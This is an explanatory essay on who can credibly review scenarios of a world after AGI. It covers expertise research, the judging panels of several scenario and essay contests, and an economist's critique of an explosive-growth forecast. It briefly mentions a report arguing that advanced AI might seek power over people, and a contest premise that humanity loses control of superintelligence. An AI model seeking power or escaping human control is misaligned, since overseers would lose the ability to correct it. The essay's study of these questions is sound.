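# Who can judge scenarios of a world after AGI

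## What reviewers of a post-AGI scenario are asked to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of intellectual work. A post-AGI scenario is a detailed account of what a society might look like after AGI exists and how it became that way. Research institutes, contest organisers and forecasting projects ask review panels to score these scenarios, criticise them or assign probabilities to their claims. Usually the panel has to judge whether a scenario is plausible, meaning that it could happen, even if it isn't likely.

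Definitions of AGI vary, which matters to anyone reviewing a scenario that depends on one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models did most of the drafting; the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The study also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap comes from the difference between machines being able to do a job and actually being used for it across the economy, and a post-AGI scenario is mostly about the economy.

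The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* is one example of what reviewers are given to judge. Contestants had to describe a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years, the United States, the European Union and China were in an uneasy balance of power, and no major war had broken out in the meantime. They supplied a timeline with at least two events and one figure for every year, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, and answers to a set of questions. The organisers wanted believable, internally consistent worlds and told contestants they were not asking for predictions.

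The institute brought in outsiders because it hoped the worlds would inspire real attempts to steer technology, and a world that could never come about would be a poor goal. Government planners also need someone to judge which futures are plausible. Sarma and colleagues recommend that these planners treat AGI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, preparing for those that are plausible and consequential without waiting for agreement on the odds. They also say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An AI company, for example, has a stake in which futures people take seriously.

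### Three tasks in one request

"Is this scenario plausible?" sounds like a single question, but a reviewer who takes it seriously ends up doing three different jobs.

| Task | Example of what the reviewer checks | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a single claim | "GDP rises by 25% in 2041." | Mostly present-day science |
| Checking that the claims fit together | "GDP rises by 25% a year for ten years, and over that decade the economy triples." | Logic and arithmetic, sometimes present-day science |
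| Judging the whole world believable | "In 2045 hardly anyone works for a living, and politics is calm." | Knowledge of how the future society would behave |

The growth figure of 25% a year means that the economy doubles in a little over three years. A growth economist today can compare that with the fastest growth on record and ask how much extra energy, equipment and labour (or machine labour) it would take. The comparison shows how unusual the claim is, but not whether AGI would break the old pattern. Even some single claims are entirely about the future society. For example, no present-day science settles whether most people will prefer an AI judge to a human one by 2040.

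It is easier to check whether a scenario's claims fit together. Ten years of growth at 25% multiply an economy by about 9.3, so a scenario in which it only triples contains a mistake, whatever AGI turns out to be like. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, count internal consistency among the features of a claim that a person can judge with only minimal scientific understanding. But some claims fit together badly without contradicting each other. If machines do nearly all the paid work and a tax on wages still pays for everyone's pension, a reviewer needs some knowledge of public finance to see the problem. Consistency is also a weak test, because many scenarios that are incompatible with one another can each be internally consistent.

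A reviewer cannot judge whether a whole scenario is believable by adding up verdicts on its parts. A timeline that covers 23 years with two events a year contains 46 events. If a reviewer gives each event a 95% chance and the events are independent, the chance that all 46 happen is 0.95 to the power of 46, or about 9%. So a reviewer can find every event likely and still think the whole timeline unlikely. In a real scenario the events are not independent. One breakthrough makes the next easier, which raises the chance that they all happen. How much it rises depends on how the future society works, which the reviewer doesn't know, so the reviewer is left with a general sense of whether the world seems believable.

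### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have studied that sense in other settings for decades. The most useful summary is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), in which two psychologists set out to disagree, starting from opposite experiences. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who were good at deciding what to do in a burning building. They usually think of one course of action, imagine carrying it out and, if it seems to work, do it. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had next to no value, but he found that he still felt certain after learning this.

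Kahneman and Klein accept Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a person recognizes a cue in the situation and remembers the answer that goes with it. Such intuition is skilled only if the environment has what they call high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues and outcomes. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

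A chess master has both a stable environment and quick feedback, because the rules don't change and a bad move loses the game within hours. By one estimate, a master recognizes between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight. A weather forecaster more or less has both too, and finds out the next day whether it rained. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that the forecasters largely agreed with each other. Differences between tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters, and the predictability of a task was an excellent guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein add that forecasters do less well with hail.

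Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The favourable tasks tended to involve stable subjects, recurring problems and regular feedback. The unfavourable ones tended to involve human behaviour, one-off problems and little feedback. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared among both the good and the poor performers. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at assessing unpaid invoices and much weaker at spotting fraud. Asking whether a prospective reviewer is an expert is therefore of little use without specifying the task.

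Now suppose that a panel asks her about a scenario for the year 2100. The feedback condition is not met. Neither she nor anyone who might have taught her has ever judged a post-AGI scenario and then found out whether the judgment was right, and she will probably die before 2100. Even for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

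It is harder to say whether the regularity condition fails too. Kahneman and Klein judge long-term political forecasts to have close to zero validity. They cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, in which highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also offer a thought experiment in which the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. If this picture is right, a reviewer who had lived through a dozen post-AGI centuries might still be bad at predicting the thirteenth. But politics is only one part of a scenario. Energy will still have to come from somewhere in 2100, and the scenario's arithmetic will still have to be correct. The condition may well hold for some parts of a scenario and fail for others, and much of the argument over who should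 judge is about which parts those are.

Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, the answer that arrives on its own, but a reviewer can also reason step by step and let others attack the steps. Such reasoning helps with much of the work on single claims and on fit. It helps less with the verdict on the whole world, which depends heavily on whether the scenario feels right. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence often follows the internal consistency of the information in front of them, not its quality. A scenario writer works hard to make the parts agree, so a reviewer who finds the result believable may be responding to that consistency.

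Feedback can mislead even when it arrives. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the infection and his predictions often came true. Scenario review has a mild version of the same problem. If a panel's approval helps bring a world about, as the Future of Life Institute hoped its contest might, the panel's later success is evidence of its influence at least as much as of its insight.

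### Doing a field's work and discussing it

A reviewer may not need to have lived in a world to judge an account of it. Sports coaches and critics often judge what they cannot do themselves. Collins and Evans, two sociologists of science, distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough to contribute to the work of a field. Interactional expertise is enough to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, but not to do it.

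Harry Collins uses himself as an example. He spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the "power-recycled" configuration that the big detectors would need. It had not. Collins then asked whether a new configuration could bring new noise. Barish replied that of course it could, though he regarded that sort of noise as a matter of engineering. Collins could not have built any of the equipment, but he had asked a physicist's question. He later passed a test in which he posed as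 a gravitational-wave physicist, though the test excluded mathematical questions.

Collins and Evans say that peer review would be impossible if reviewers lacked interactional expertise. They also call this expertise parasitical, because someone who only talks about a practice needs regular contact with people who engage in it, or their talk deteriorates and becomes inaccurate. They present this as an idea that still needs testing. Collins could learn to talk physics because there were physicists to talk to. A post-AGI society has no inhabitants yet, so nobody can have expertise in it, either from living in it or from talking to people who do.

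Looking beyond the universities does not help either. Collins and Evans base expertise on experience, with or without certificates. In their best-known case, sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, had no certificates but understood how sheep behaved on contaminated hills after the Chernobyl disaster, and in some respects they knew more than the government's scientists. Nobody has comparable experience of a post-AGI world.

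The closest available kind of expertise is what Collins and Evans call referred expertise. The manager of a large physics project may never have worked in most of its specialities, but she has worked in a related one and knows from experience what a contribution looks like. An economist who reviews a post-AGI economy claims similar expertise. Collins and Evans accept this claim for managers but distrust it when the fields are further apart, because they say scientists' views of remote fields nearly always rest on myths about science. Part of the economist's task, though, is to judge how remote a post-AGI economy is from the present one.

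They also classify the study of global warming as a "reflexive historical science", which deals with a single unrepeatable course of events whose outcome changes with what people decide along the way. They do not expect specialists in such a science to settle their debates in the foreseeable future, and they would add experts on politics and policy to the natural scientists. A post-AGI scenario fits this description at least as well as global warming does. Reviewers of such scenarios do disagree widely, but this does not necessarily mean that the organiser has picked the wrong people.

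### What could stand in for experience

Nobody has experience of a world after AGI, so reviewers need some other qualification. Sarma and colleagues would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers, because they think AGI forecasters draw on too few disciplines. Their argument supports including more disciplines but doesn't settle whose judgment should count most.

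Economists can argue that scarcity, prices and investment will keep working in familiar ways whether people or machines do the work. Historians consider the record of earlier upheavals the best substitute for evidence from a post-AGI world, because those upheavals actually happened. Security analysts already study contingencies that have not occurred and may never occur, and they would apply the same methods here. AI researchers know the machines, and think everything else in a scenario follows from what the machines can do. Practised forecasters point to their scores on questions that have already been resolved. Sceptics answer that none of this expertise extends to a post-AGI society, and that nobody is qualified to judge one. People who build panels anyway rely on procedure. They give each reviewer only the part of the scenario she knows something about, and record where the reviewers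 disagree.

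## Who has sat on the panels

Sponsors have usually picked the reviewers themselves, mostly choosing people who already worked on AI risk or told stories for a living. Sponsors vary widely in how much they disclose about their panels. One funder put its reviewers' names, numbers and objections in a public spreadsheet, while the organiser of a well-known scenario contest announced its winners without saying who had chosen them.

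### The Future of Life Institute's two contests

The Future of Life Institute counted 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries, in its 2022 worldbuilding contest. Anna Yelizarova, one of the organisers, explained the judging in the institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The judges had one month to choose 20 finalists. For another month, anyone could read the finalists' worlds, vote, comment and say which futures they liked. The judges would then use this feedback to rank the finalists.

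A month isn't long for so much material. According to its announcement, the Future of Life Institute allowed each entry up to 2,000 words of stories and 3,750 words of answers, plus the timeline and a piece of art, film or music. Together, 144 full-length entries would come to more than 800,000 words. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) mentions a screening stage, so some entries may have had only a quick look.

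The contest page, the podcast and the newsletter do not give the judges' names, professions or scores. They also do not say how the public voted or how much the votes counted. A reader therefore cannot tell from them whether an economist looked at the GDP figures in the winning timelines. Researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and another Cambridge centre entered as a joint team and took second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). An organiser looking for expert judges might have approached these researchers first.

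The public round may not have reached far beyond people already interested in the subject. Jackson Wagner, one of the finalists, shared the institute's request for feedback on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a regular topic. He recommended his favourite entries and included his own. The newsletter that announced the winners still invited feedback, although comments could no longer affect the ranking.

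The judges had little reason to test the largest assumptions in the entries, because the institute had made those assumptions itself. Its ground rules guaranteed peace after AGI and ruled out other global catastrophes and dystopia. The institute said it wanted contestants to concentrate on how the world might achieve this. A judge could therefore reasonably take the peace as given and ask how well an entry explained it. An entry could do well on that question even if the judge thought peace very unlikely, so a prize is not evidence that the institute's assumptions are realistic.

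Some readers of the announcement thought the premises were a mistake. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by a complete transformation of the world, and concluded that no story could both follow the rules and be plausible. If that reader was right, the judges had to give prizes to implausible worlds. Another reader suggested that the term AGI is vague enough for a contestant to apply it to the technology that exists seven years before the transformation, and set the story two years before the transformation.

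One of the people who had set the rules replied that they wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting". The organisers had kept the rest of the world much as it is so that they could vary one thing at a time. The same person cited Metaculus, a forecasting site, where forecasters then saw about a 20% chance that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take more than five years. That is easily enough to make the premise plausible, though the forecasters thought it would probably turn out false.

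A commenter wanted the institute to tell contestants that it was cheating to reach a good future by making the problem easy. The commenter imagined asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. The writers would make the virus less infectious, the vaccines better and the public more obedient, without noticing that nobody could choose these things. A government that planned from such stories might impose lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too weak to control the virus. Judges would need technical knowledge to enforce a rule against making the problem easy, because they would have to know which features of AI development people can influence.

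At least one winner had similar doubts about his own entry. On *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series based on the contest, he called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it does in his story and still be handled carefully enough for people to have much chance of survival. His best guess was that AGI would develop much more slowly. His entry was still within the rules, because the institute had asked for plausible worlds, not probable ones. But the judges' approval is little evidence that his world could happen if he himself thought it so contrived.

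The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) was a contest for creative work explaining what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. It offered prizes and attracted more than 180 submissions. The institute chose nine judges, whom it described as leaders in the science and communication of AI risks, and they voted on three criteria. The results include the judges' comments, signed with first names, but no scores.

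Most of the comments are about communication. One judge, Eddy, struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated film, and Beatrice was pleased that another video lasted only nine minutes. Occasionally the judges commented on the future itself. Alexis thought the predictions in a graphic novel set in 2052 were "relatively accurate", but she didn't explain how anyone could judge that. Justin complained that in a video game where the player runs an AI company, nearly every technological advance seemed to lower the score for benefit to humanity, which left him confused about cause and effect. An economist might have made the same objection, but objections of this kind are rare among the comments.

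These were reasonable judges for a public education contest, but their choices are weaker evidence of what superintelligence would do. The institute had told entrants that humanity should expect to lose control of superintelligence by default, so an artist who thought it harmless could not answer the question. The 2022 contest's rules prohibited catastrophes. The institute's beliefs may have been the same for both contests, because it wanted hopeful goals from one and warnings from the other. But the winners of either contest cannot show which kind of future is more believable.

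### Open Philanthropy as its own judge

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, ran an essay contest in 2023 to improve its own thinking. Entrants wrote arguments rather than scenarios, addressing either the probability that AGI would arrive by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for six essays and said the winners would be those that did most to inform a panel of its employees.

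Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) also allow contractors as judges, and require all judges to be familiar with the development and risks of advanced AI. One or two judges would read every essay without knowing who wrote it and remove those not written in good faith. One to four would then choose at least 24 finalists, and one to eight would choose the winners, so the rules allowed a single person to award all six prizes.

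Judges gave each essay two marks out of ten. The first, worth 67%, was for uncovering considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it might be. The second, worth 33%, was for clarifying the concepts behind those beliefs. An excellent argument for what the judges already believed could therefore lose to a weaker one that changed their minds. This makes sense for an organisation that wants to find its own mistakes, but it would be an odd way to choose the most accurate essay.

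An essay's score also depended on the judges' initial views. Their probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their probabilities for catastrophe from about 5% to about 50%. An essay arguing for 45% might greatly change one panelist's estimate and leave another's unchanged. Open Philanthropy kept the names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one person's beliefs, but it said that its published work on AI broadly represented the panel's views.

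In the discussion under Open Philanthropy's announcement, the philosopher David Thorstad, who has criticised arguments about existential risk, objected to the panel. He said that the foundation, and effective altruists in general, had strong and unusual views about the future of AI, and that a panel more representative of the field would give the contest broader credibility.

Jason Schukraft replied for Open Philanthropy, accepting much of the criticism and sharing the worry about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic outlook, and he feared that the staff might miss an excellent point from someone else because they were less familiar with that person's style and standards of argument. The foundation had considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted essays that would change its own views, which an outsider would find harder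 to represent. Schukraft said he was also working on a separate project with people who disagreed about AI risk, to find out which disagreements mattered most.

Other commenters argued both sides. One imagined an entrant winning by appealing to a social conservative on the panel with arguments that didn't persuade Open Philanthropy, which would then have paid for something it couldn't use. Another replied that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that are, and that research on group deliberation gives like-minded groups little reason to trust that they can tell the difference. A third pointed out that almost no organisation hands its main decisions to an independent board, and that if Open Philanthropy listened to such a board but made its own decisions, it would be doing what the contest already did.

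According to one comment, a foundation judging a scientific prize would normally put one or two of its own people on the panel and fill most of the other seats with scientists, academics and people from industry, chosen for their knowledge of the subject and their standing among their peers. It might add a generalist, such as a university president. It would keep the prize open for at least six months so that people could do original research. Open Philanthropy's contest was open for less than three months, although it also accepted work published since the previous September.

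Schukraft's defence works for the contest he was running, since nobody knows better than the staff whether they have changed their minds. But it means that a prize shows outsiders only that an essay changed the views of some people at Open Philanthropy, not that experts found it sound. The defence also doesn't address his own worry that judges might fail to recognise a good argument from an unfamiliar tradition. Such judges need someone from that tradition to point the argument out, and an outsider could do this without having a vote.

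### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy had already used outside reviewers for a report by one of its own researchers, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The report argues from six premises that advanced AI systems might seek power over people and cause a catastrophe. The foundation asked a mixed group to review a draft, give a probability for each premise and state their main objections. Twelve people let it publish their reviews, and ten of them, including Thorstad, gave their names.

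Open Philanthropy approached some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, whether by being more worried or less. It asked some because it wanted to know how thoughtful people from other backgrounds would react. It also told the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, that it would welcome reviews from people there. Open Philanthropy sought disagreement more deliberately than the Future of Life Institute did in either of its contests, and the reviewers' probabilities differed widely.

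Their professions were less varied. At least four of the ten named reviewers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, Thorstad and David Wallace) are academic philosophers. Others, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, already worked on AI risk. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist also reviewed the report anonymously. When the reviews came out, a reader was surprised that so few of the reviewers were mainstream machine-learning researchers. The reply was that more such reviews would be welcome, but learning how this group in particular would react had not been a priority.

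Philosophers are well suited to part of the job, such as finding a step in an argument that doesn't follow or a word that changes its meaning halfway through. They have no special advantage in judging whether it will be easy in practice to train a system that doesn't seek power.

An academic economist who specialises in AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format, so readers don't know whether this economist accepted the argument. Economists might ask whether competition between AI systems would keep any one of them in check. Leopold Aschenbrenner raised a similar point in his published review, where he compared a misaligned AI to a powerful and hostile state that other states hold back, but readers don't know how the specialist would answer it.

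In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters, people selected because their past forecasts were unusually accurate. They completed nearly the same survey as the other reviewers. Both groups' individual numbers and comments are public, so anyone can compare them.

### Storytellers, humanities scholars and sponsors

Several smaller contests have drawn their judges from elsewhere. Iowa State University (2024) asked students to invent game worlds shaped by AI. Youth4Disarmament, a United Nations disarmament programme for young people, introduces its panel in *Meet our Sci-fAI Futures Panel of Judges*. XPRIZE (2026), which runs large prize competitions, named the judges of a contest for optimistic science-fiction films.

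| Contest | Judges | Kind of future invited |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa State University, game worlds | Humanities and gaming experts, including a scholar of philosophy and religious studies | Near or distant, utopian, dystopian or in between |
| Youth4Disarmament, Sci-fAI Futures | A panel that included a specialist in international affairs, AI and cybersecurity | Futures shaped by AI |
| XPRIZE, Future Vision | Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, novelist Neal Stephenson, Google vice-president Mira Lane and Rod Roddenberry, head of Roddenberry Entertainment | Hopeful futures made possible by technology |

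The XPRIZE panel suits a film competition. Stephenson, a novelist, has spent decades making invented societies convincing, which is useful when the winner gets $2.5 million towards a feature film. But Kahneman and Klein's warning about coherent stories applies to the people who write them as well as those who read them. Tyson can say whether a spacecraft obeys the laws of physics. Neither man's work helps much in judging whether a society without jobs would be stable.

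Fortune (2026) describes the prize as an attempt to change the narrative about a genre that is often dystopian, and names Google as a backer. Lane, one of the four judges, is a Google executive. A company building AI therefore helped pay for the optimistic films, and one of its executives helped choose the best one. This doesn't make Lane a dishonest judge, and a panel for optimistic films would not have included a committed pessimist anyway.

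Other sponsors have narrowed the range of entries before judging began. Existential Hope, a project that promotes hopeful visions of the future, required entrants to its 2026 worldbuilding challenge to first complete a free course called *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*. Keep the Future Human, a campaign built around an essay of the same name, invited videos summarising the essay's arguments and a story about someone in 2050 looking back on how humanity came to flourish. That contest could not have been a fair test of the essay, whoever judged it, because the essay's critics had no reason to enter.

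### The missing disciplines

Philosophers, AI-risk specialists and people who communicate or tell stories about technology have often sat on these panels. Security policy was represented only in the disarmament contest. Iowa State's history department co-sponsored the game-world contest with the English department, but historians are otherwise rare. Demographers, political scientists and specialists in public finance are also rare, although the Future of Life Institute asked its contestants about life expectancy, the distribution of wealth and where national decisions are made.

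Time and convenience may explain some of the gap in expertise. A growth economist may not have time to read 144 imagined worlds, and a sponsor will find it easier to ask people it already knows. Some of the gap also comes from what sponsors wanted, since a contest for inspiring films doesn't need a demographer. The gap matters when somebody later cites the winning world as plausible, because the people best placed to check its individual claims may never have seen it.

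Economists are the most surprising absence from the panels, since so much of a post-AGI scenario is about work, growth and who owns the machines. But Open Philanthropy did persuade several to review another of its reports, on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, and their reviews are public.

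## The case for economists

The case for economists as reviewers is that they can make predictions about societies they have never seen, and a society after AGI is another of these. For example, an economist can predict that a failed harvest will raise the price of bread in a country she has never visited. She doesn't need to know much about its customs, because the prediction depends only on bread being scarce, sellers being free to raise their prices and buyers wanting to eat.

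### Applying tested theory to an unseen economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has defended this view since at least 2008. He advises testing theories "near", where data are plentiful, and applying them "far". Theories about remote things are easy to invent because nothing close at hand will contradict them. An astronomer who proposes a new kind of matter to explain empty regions of the distant universe should therefore first ask where that matter would show up locally. Similarly, someone who wants to understand an economy run by machines should use concepts that already work on familiar economies and distrust those invented for the occasion. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned this approach in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), and Hanson replied that he relied mostly on abstractions from the literature on economic growth.

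Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies the method at length. It assumes that engineers can scan human brains and run working copies, which he calls ems, on computers. He then uses mostly standard economics to work out how the ems would live. He concludes, among other things, that their wages would fall close to the cost of running them. The argument for this conclusion needs three premises.

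The first premise is scarcity. Ems need computers, which take energy, materials and space, and hardware running one em can't run another at the same time. The second is competition. Suppose that hardware for one em costs $5,000 a year and an em can earn $60,000. Anyone who makes another copy gains $55,000 a year, so people keep making copies. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers the wage, until the wage reaches about $5,000 and copying is no longer profitable. The third premise is that somebody responds to the incentive. A few people are enough, because they can make as many copies as the market will take.

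Hanson thinks the conclusion carries over from human labour markets because none of the premises depends on what the workers are made of. But the argument requires many separate owners. A grant proposal that Open Philanthropy published called Hanson unusually well qualified to analyse a world with many competing AI systems. It cited his nine years of writing AI software and described economics as a discipline that mainly studies societies with several centres of power. If a single AI system ends up controlling everything, much of economic theory no longer applies.

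A reader of Hanson's advice raised the more general objection that a local test can mislead if the thing tested changes. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans appeared. Hanson answered that it was hard to say what evidence such observers would have had, and that some might not have had enough to do a decent job. So he accepts that his method could fail for an event about as large as the one a post-AGI scenario describes. But he claims only that a theory that has passed some tests is a safer guide than one that has passed none, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't show otherwise.

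Yudkowsky's and Hanson's forecasts about AI haven't resolved the matter. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an online discussion of whose predictions had held up better, one commenter considered a few questions settled but thought it reasonable to wait before judging most.

Sceptics of forecasting often cite the philosopher Karl Popper. In a passage that Vaden Masrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Popper argues that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on knowledge that people don't have yet. He adds that this doesn't rule out every kind of social prediction, and that people can still test social theories. His argument therefore allows for the conditional claims that economists make, such as "if copying is cheap and legal, wages will fall". A scenario writer supplies the condition by assuming that AGI exists.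 But a post-AGI society would keep making discoveries, perhaps faster than before, and each one could undermine the assumptions behind the next prediction.

### An economist reads a forecast of explosive growth

The most instructive published example of an economist judging such a scenario is Benjamin Jones's review of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a June 2021 report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson asked whether AI could raise growth to 30% a year by 2100. Jones, who had written a theoretical paper on AI and growth with two other economists, thought the report balanced and clear but disagreed with its odds. He called 30% growth "very unlikely" and declined to be more precise.

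An organiser can't average "very unlikely" with another reviewer's number or score it later, because it might mean 10% or 0.1%. But Jones gave his reasons, and an organiser can check those one at a time.

Jones first questioned the historical precedent. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so it could do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting figure, which nobody knows well. If early growth was 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth look possible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The difference between the two rates depends much less on the starting figure, and is about three percentage points in each case. Readers can accept this objection without any view about AI, because it concerns only arithmetic and data. Davidson agreed that it weakened his argument and said he would rely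 on the argument less. He also suggested counting only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings of world output, which excludes zero but still leaves some choice of starting figure.

According to Jones, 30% growth would double living standards about every two and a half years and make people roughly 1,000 times richer after 25 years. (Exact compounding gives about 700.) Average income in the United States is now about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation, so the gains over those 25 years would have to be ten times those of all human history, which Jones found hard to imagine.

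Davidson replied with a short dialogue between two economists in 1600. The first notes that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3% and won't rule out another tenfold rise. The second says history only shows that growth can increase by 0.3 points, and that 3% would be crazy because the economy would double in only 25 years. Growth did later rise tenfold, as the first economist thought possible.

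The dialogue is a good answer to anyone who treats the strangeness of a number as evidence against it. It supports the ratio less well, because Davidson picked a date before a great acceleration. An economist in 1900 could have used the same ratio to argue that 30% growth was possible in the twentieth century, but growth in the leading economies stayed in the low single digits. Davidson wanted people to look at the mechanisms without a strong bias either way, and he didn't claim that the precedent proved anything.

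He also pointed out that much early progress had gone into feeding more people, which left the average person no richer. Jones agreed that he might have overstated the comparison with all of history, but said that duration mattered more. A hundred years at 30% would multiply income by about 250 billion, which he considered practically the same as infinite growth. He found a limited period, such as a decade, "more plausible". Even a decade at 30% would make an economy about 14 times larger, enough for a very strange scenario.

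Jones also objected that adjustment would be costly. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would almost surely require new equipment and infrastructure throughout the economy. The change from horses to aircraft replaced most stables with airports. A change hundreds of times larger would make the airports obsolete too, and aircraft owners and pilots would try to stop it. Jones had evidence for the political part of this argument. Most people live in countries that don't fully use technologies already available elsewhere, and incomes there are often 5 to 20 times lower than in the richest countries, and sometimes 100 times lower. He was less persuasive when he asked whether the new transport might be a railway that crosses the United States in one minute, because his failure to think of a replacement for aircraft is weak evidence that AGI couldn't find one.

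Davidson suggested a way around the infrastructure problem. Some people already spend more than $1 million a year, while average world income is about $10,000, so giving everyone the same basket of goods would raise output a hundredfold without any new kind of product. Jones answered that this was a different subject. Theories of AI and growth are about the most advanced economies, while development economics studies why poor countries stay poor, and its usual explanations include corruption, conflict and weak property rights. He had seen no argument that AI would solve those problems. Davidson replied that skills also explain part of the gap, since highly skilled people who move to poor countries still earn high salaries, and AI could supply skills directly. Jones had done what a specialist reviewer can do best, which is to recognise that a large and mostly discouraging literature already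 covers a claim that looks like simple arithmetic.

### How much a bottleneck matters

Jones put most weight on bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Yet such machines now have little effect on GDP, because corn became cheaper as farmers became more productive. Agriculture has shrunk from about half of the American economy to a couple of per cent. The cost of computing has fallen even faster, but overall economic growth seems, if anything, to have slowed. Spending moves to whatever remains difficult, such as mending a broken leg or getting across town. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

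This argument rests on theory and a long record, and Jones and Davidson can both do calculations based on it. Jones said that if AI did half of the economy's tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson did the same calculation and got a fourfold rise.

The difference comes from the value of one parameter, ρ. In the formula economists commonly use, AI multiplies output by (1 − s) to the power of 1/ρ, where s is the share of tasks that AI does infinitely well. The more negative ρ is, the less easily people can make do with more of one thing and less of another. Davidson used −0.5, which he understood to be a standard value, so if AI does half of tasks, output is multiplied by 0.5 to the power of −2, which is 4. Jones didn't give his value in the exchange, but a 50% rise implies about −1.7 in this formula. Extending the calculation to larger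 shares shows how much the multiplier depends on ρ.

| Share of tasks AI does | Gain if ρ is −0.5 | Gain if ρ is −1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times (5 years of 30% growth) | 1.5 times (1.5 years) |
| 90% | 100 times (18 years) | About 4 times (5 years) |
| 99% | 10,000 times (35 years) | About 15 times (10 years) |

A scenario in which AI does half of all tasks and growth stays at 30% for a generation therefore fails on either value. Few reviewers without training in economics would notice. But the table also shows how much the result depends on the share of tasks AI can do, and economists have no special knowledge of that share.

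If AI did everything, the formula would set no limit. Jones doubted that AI would do everything, and thought some tasks wouldn't speed up even if it did. For example, adding self-driving cars to a road doesn't get anyone across town faster and may cause a traffic jam. Similarly, an AI system with a brilliant theory of physics might still have to wait years for someone to build a bigger particle collider.

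Davidson had also suggested that output could grow a great deal before falling prices began to limit the effect on GDP. Jones saw no reason for a delay, because a market with a sudden glut of legal advice clears only if the price drops. Davidson thought that political resistance from doctors, lawyers and unions might delay explosive growth but not prevent it permanently. If one region allowed full automation, its output would grow until other regions copied it or it dominated the world economy. This argument uses Hanson's premise about competition but applies it to regions rather than the owners of ems.

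### What the other reviewers made of it

Another economist spent about seven hours on Davidson's report and reviewed it far more favorably. The reviewer compared research to catching fish in a large pond with a limited stock. People have to work harder for each new idea as the easy ones run out, but AI might keep finding them at a high and constant rate. That could raise growth well above 2%, and the reviewer saw no reason to rule out 30%.

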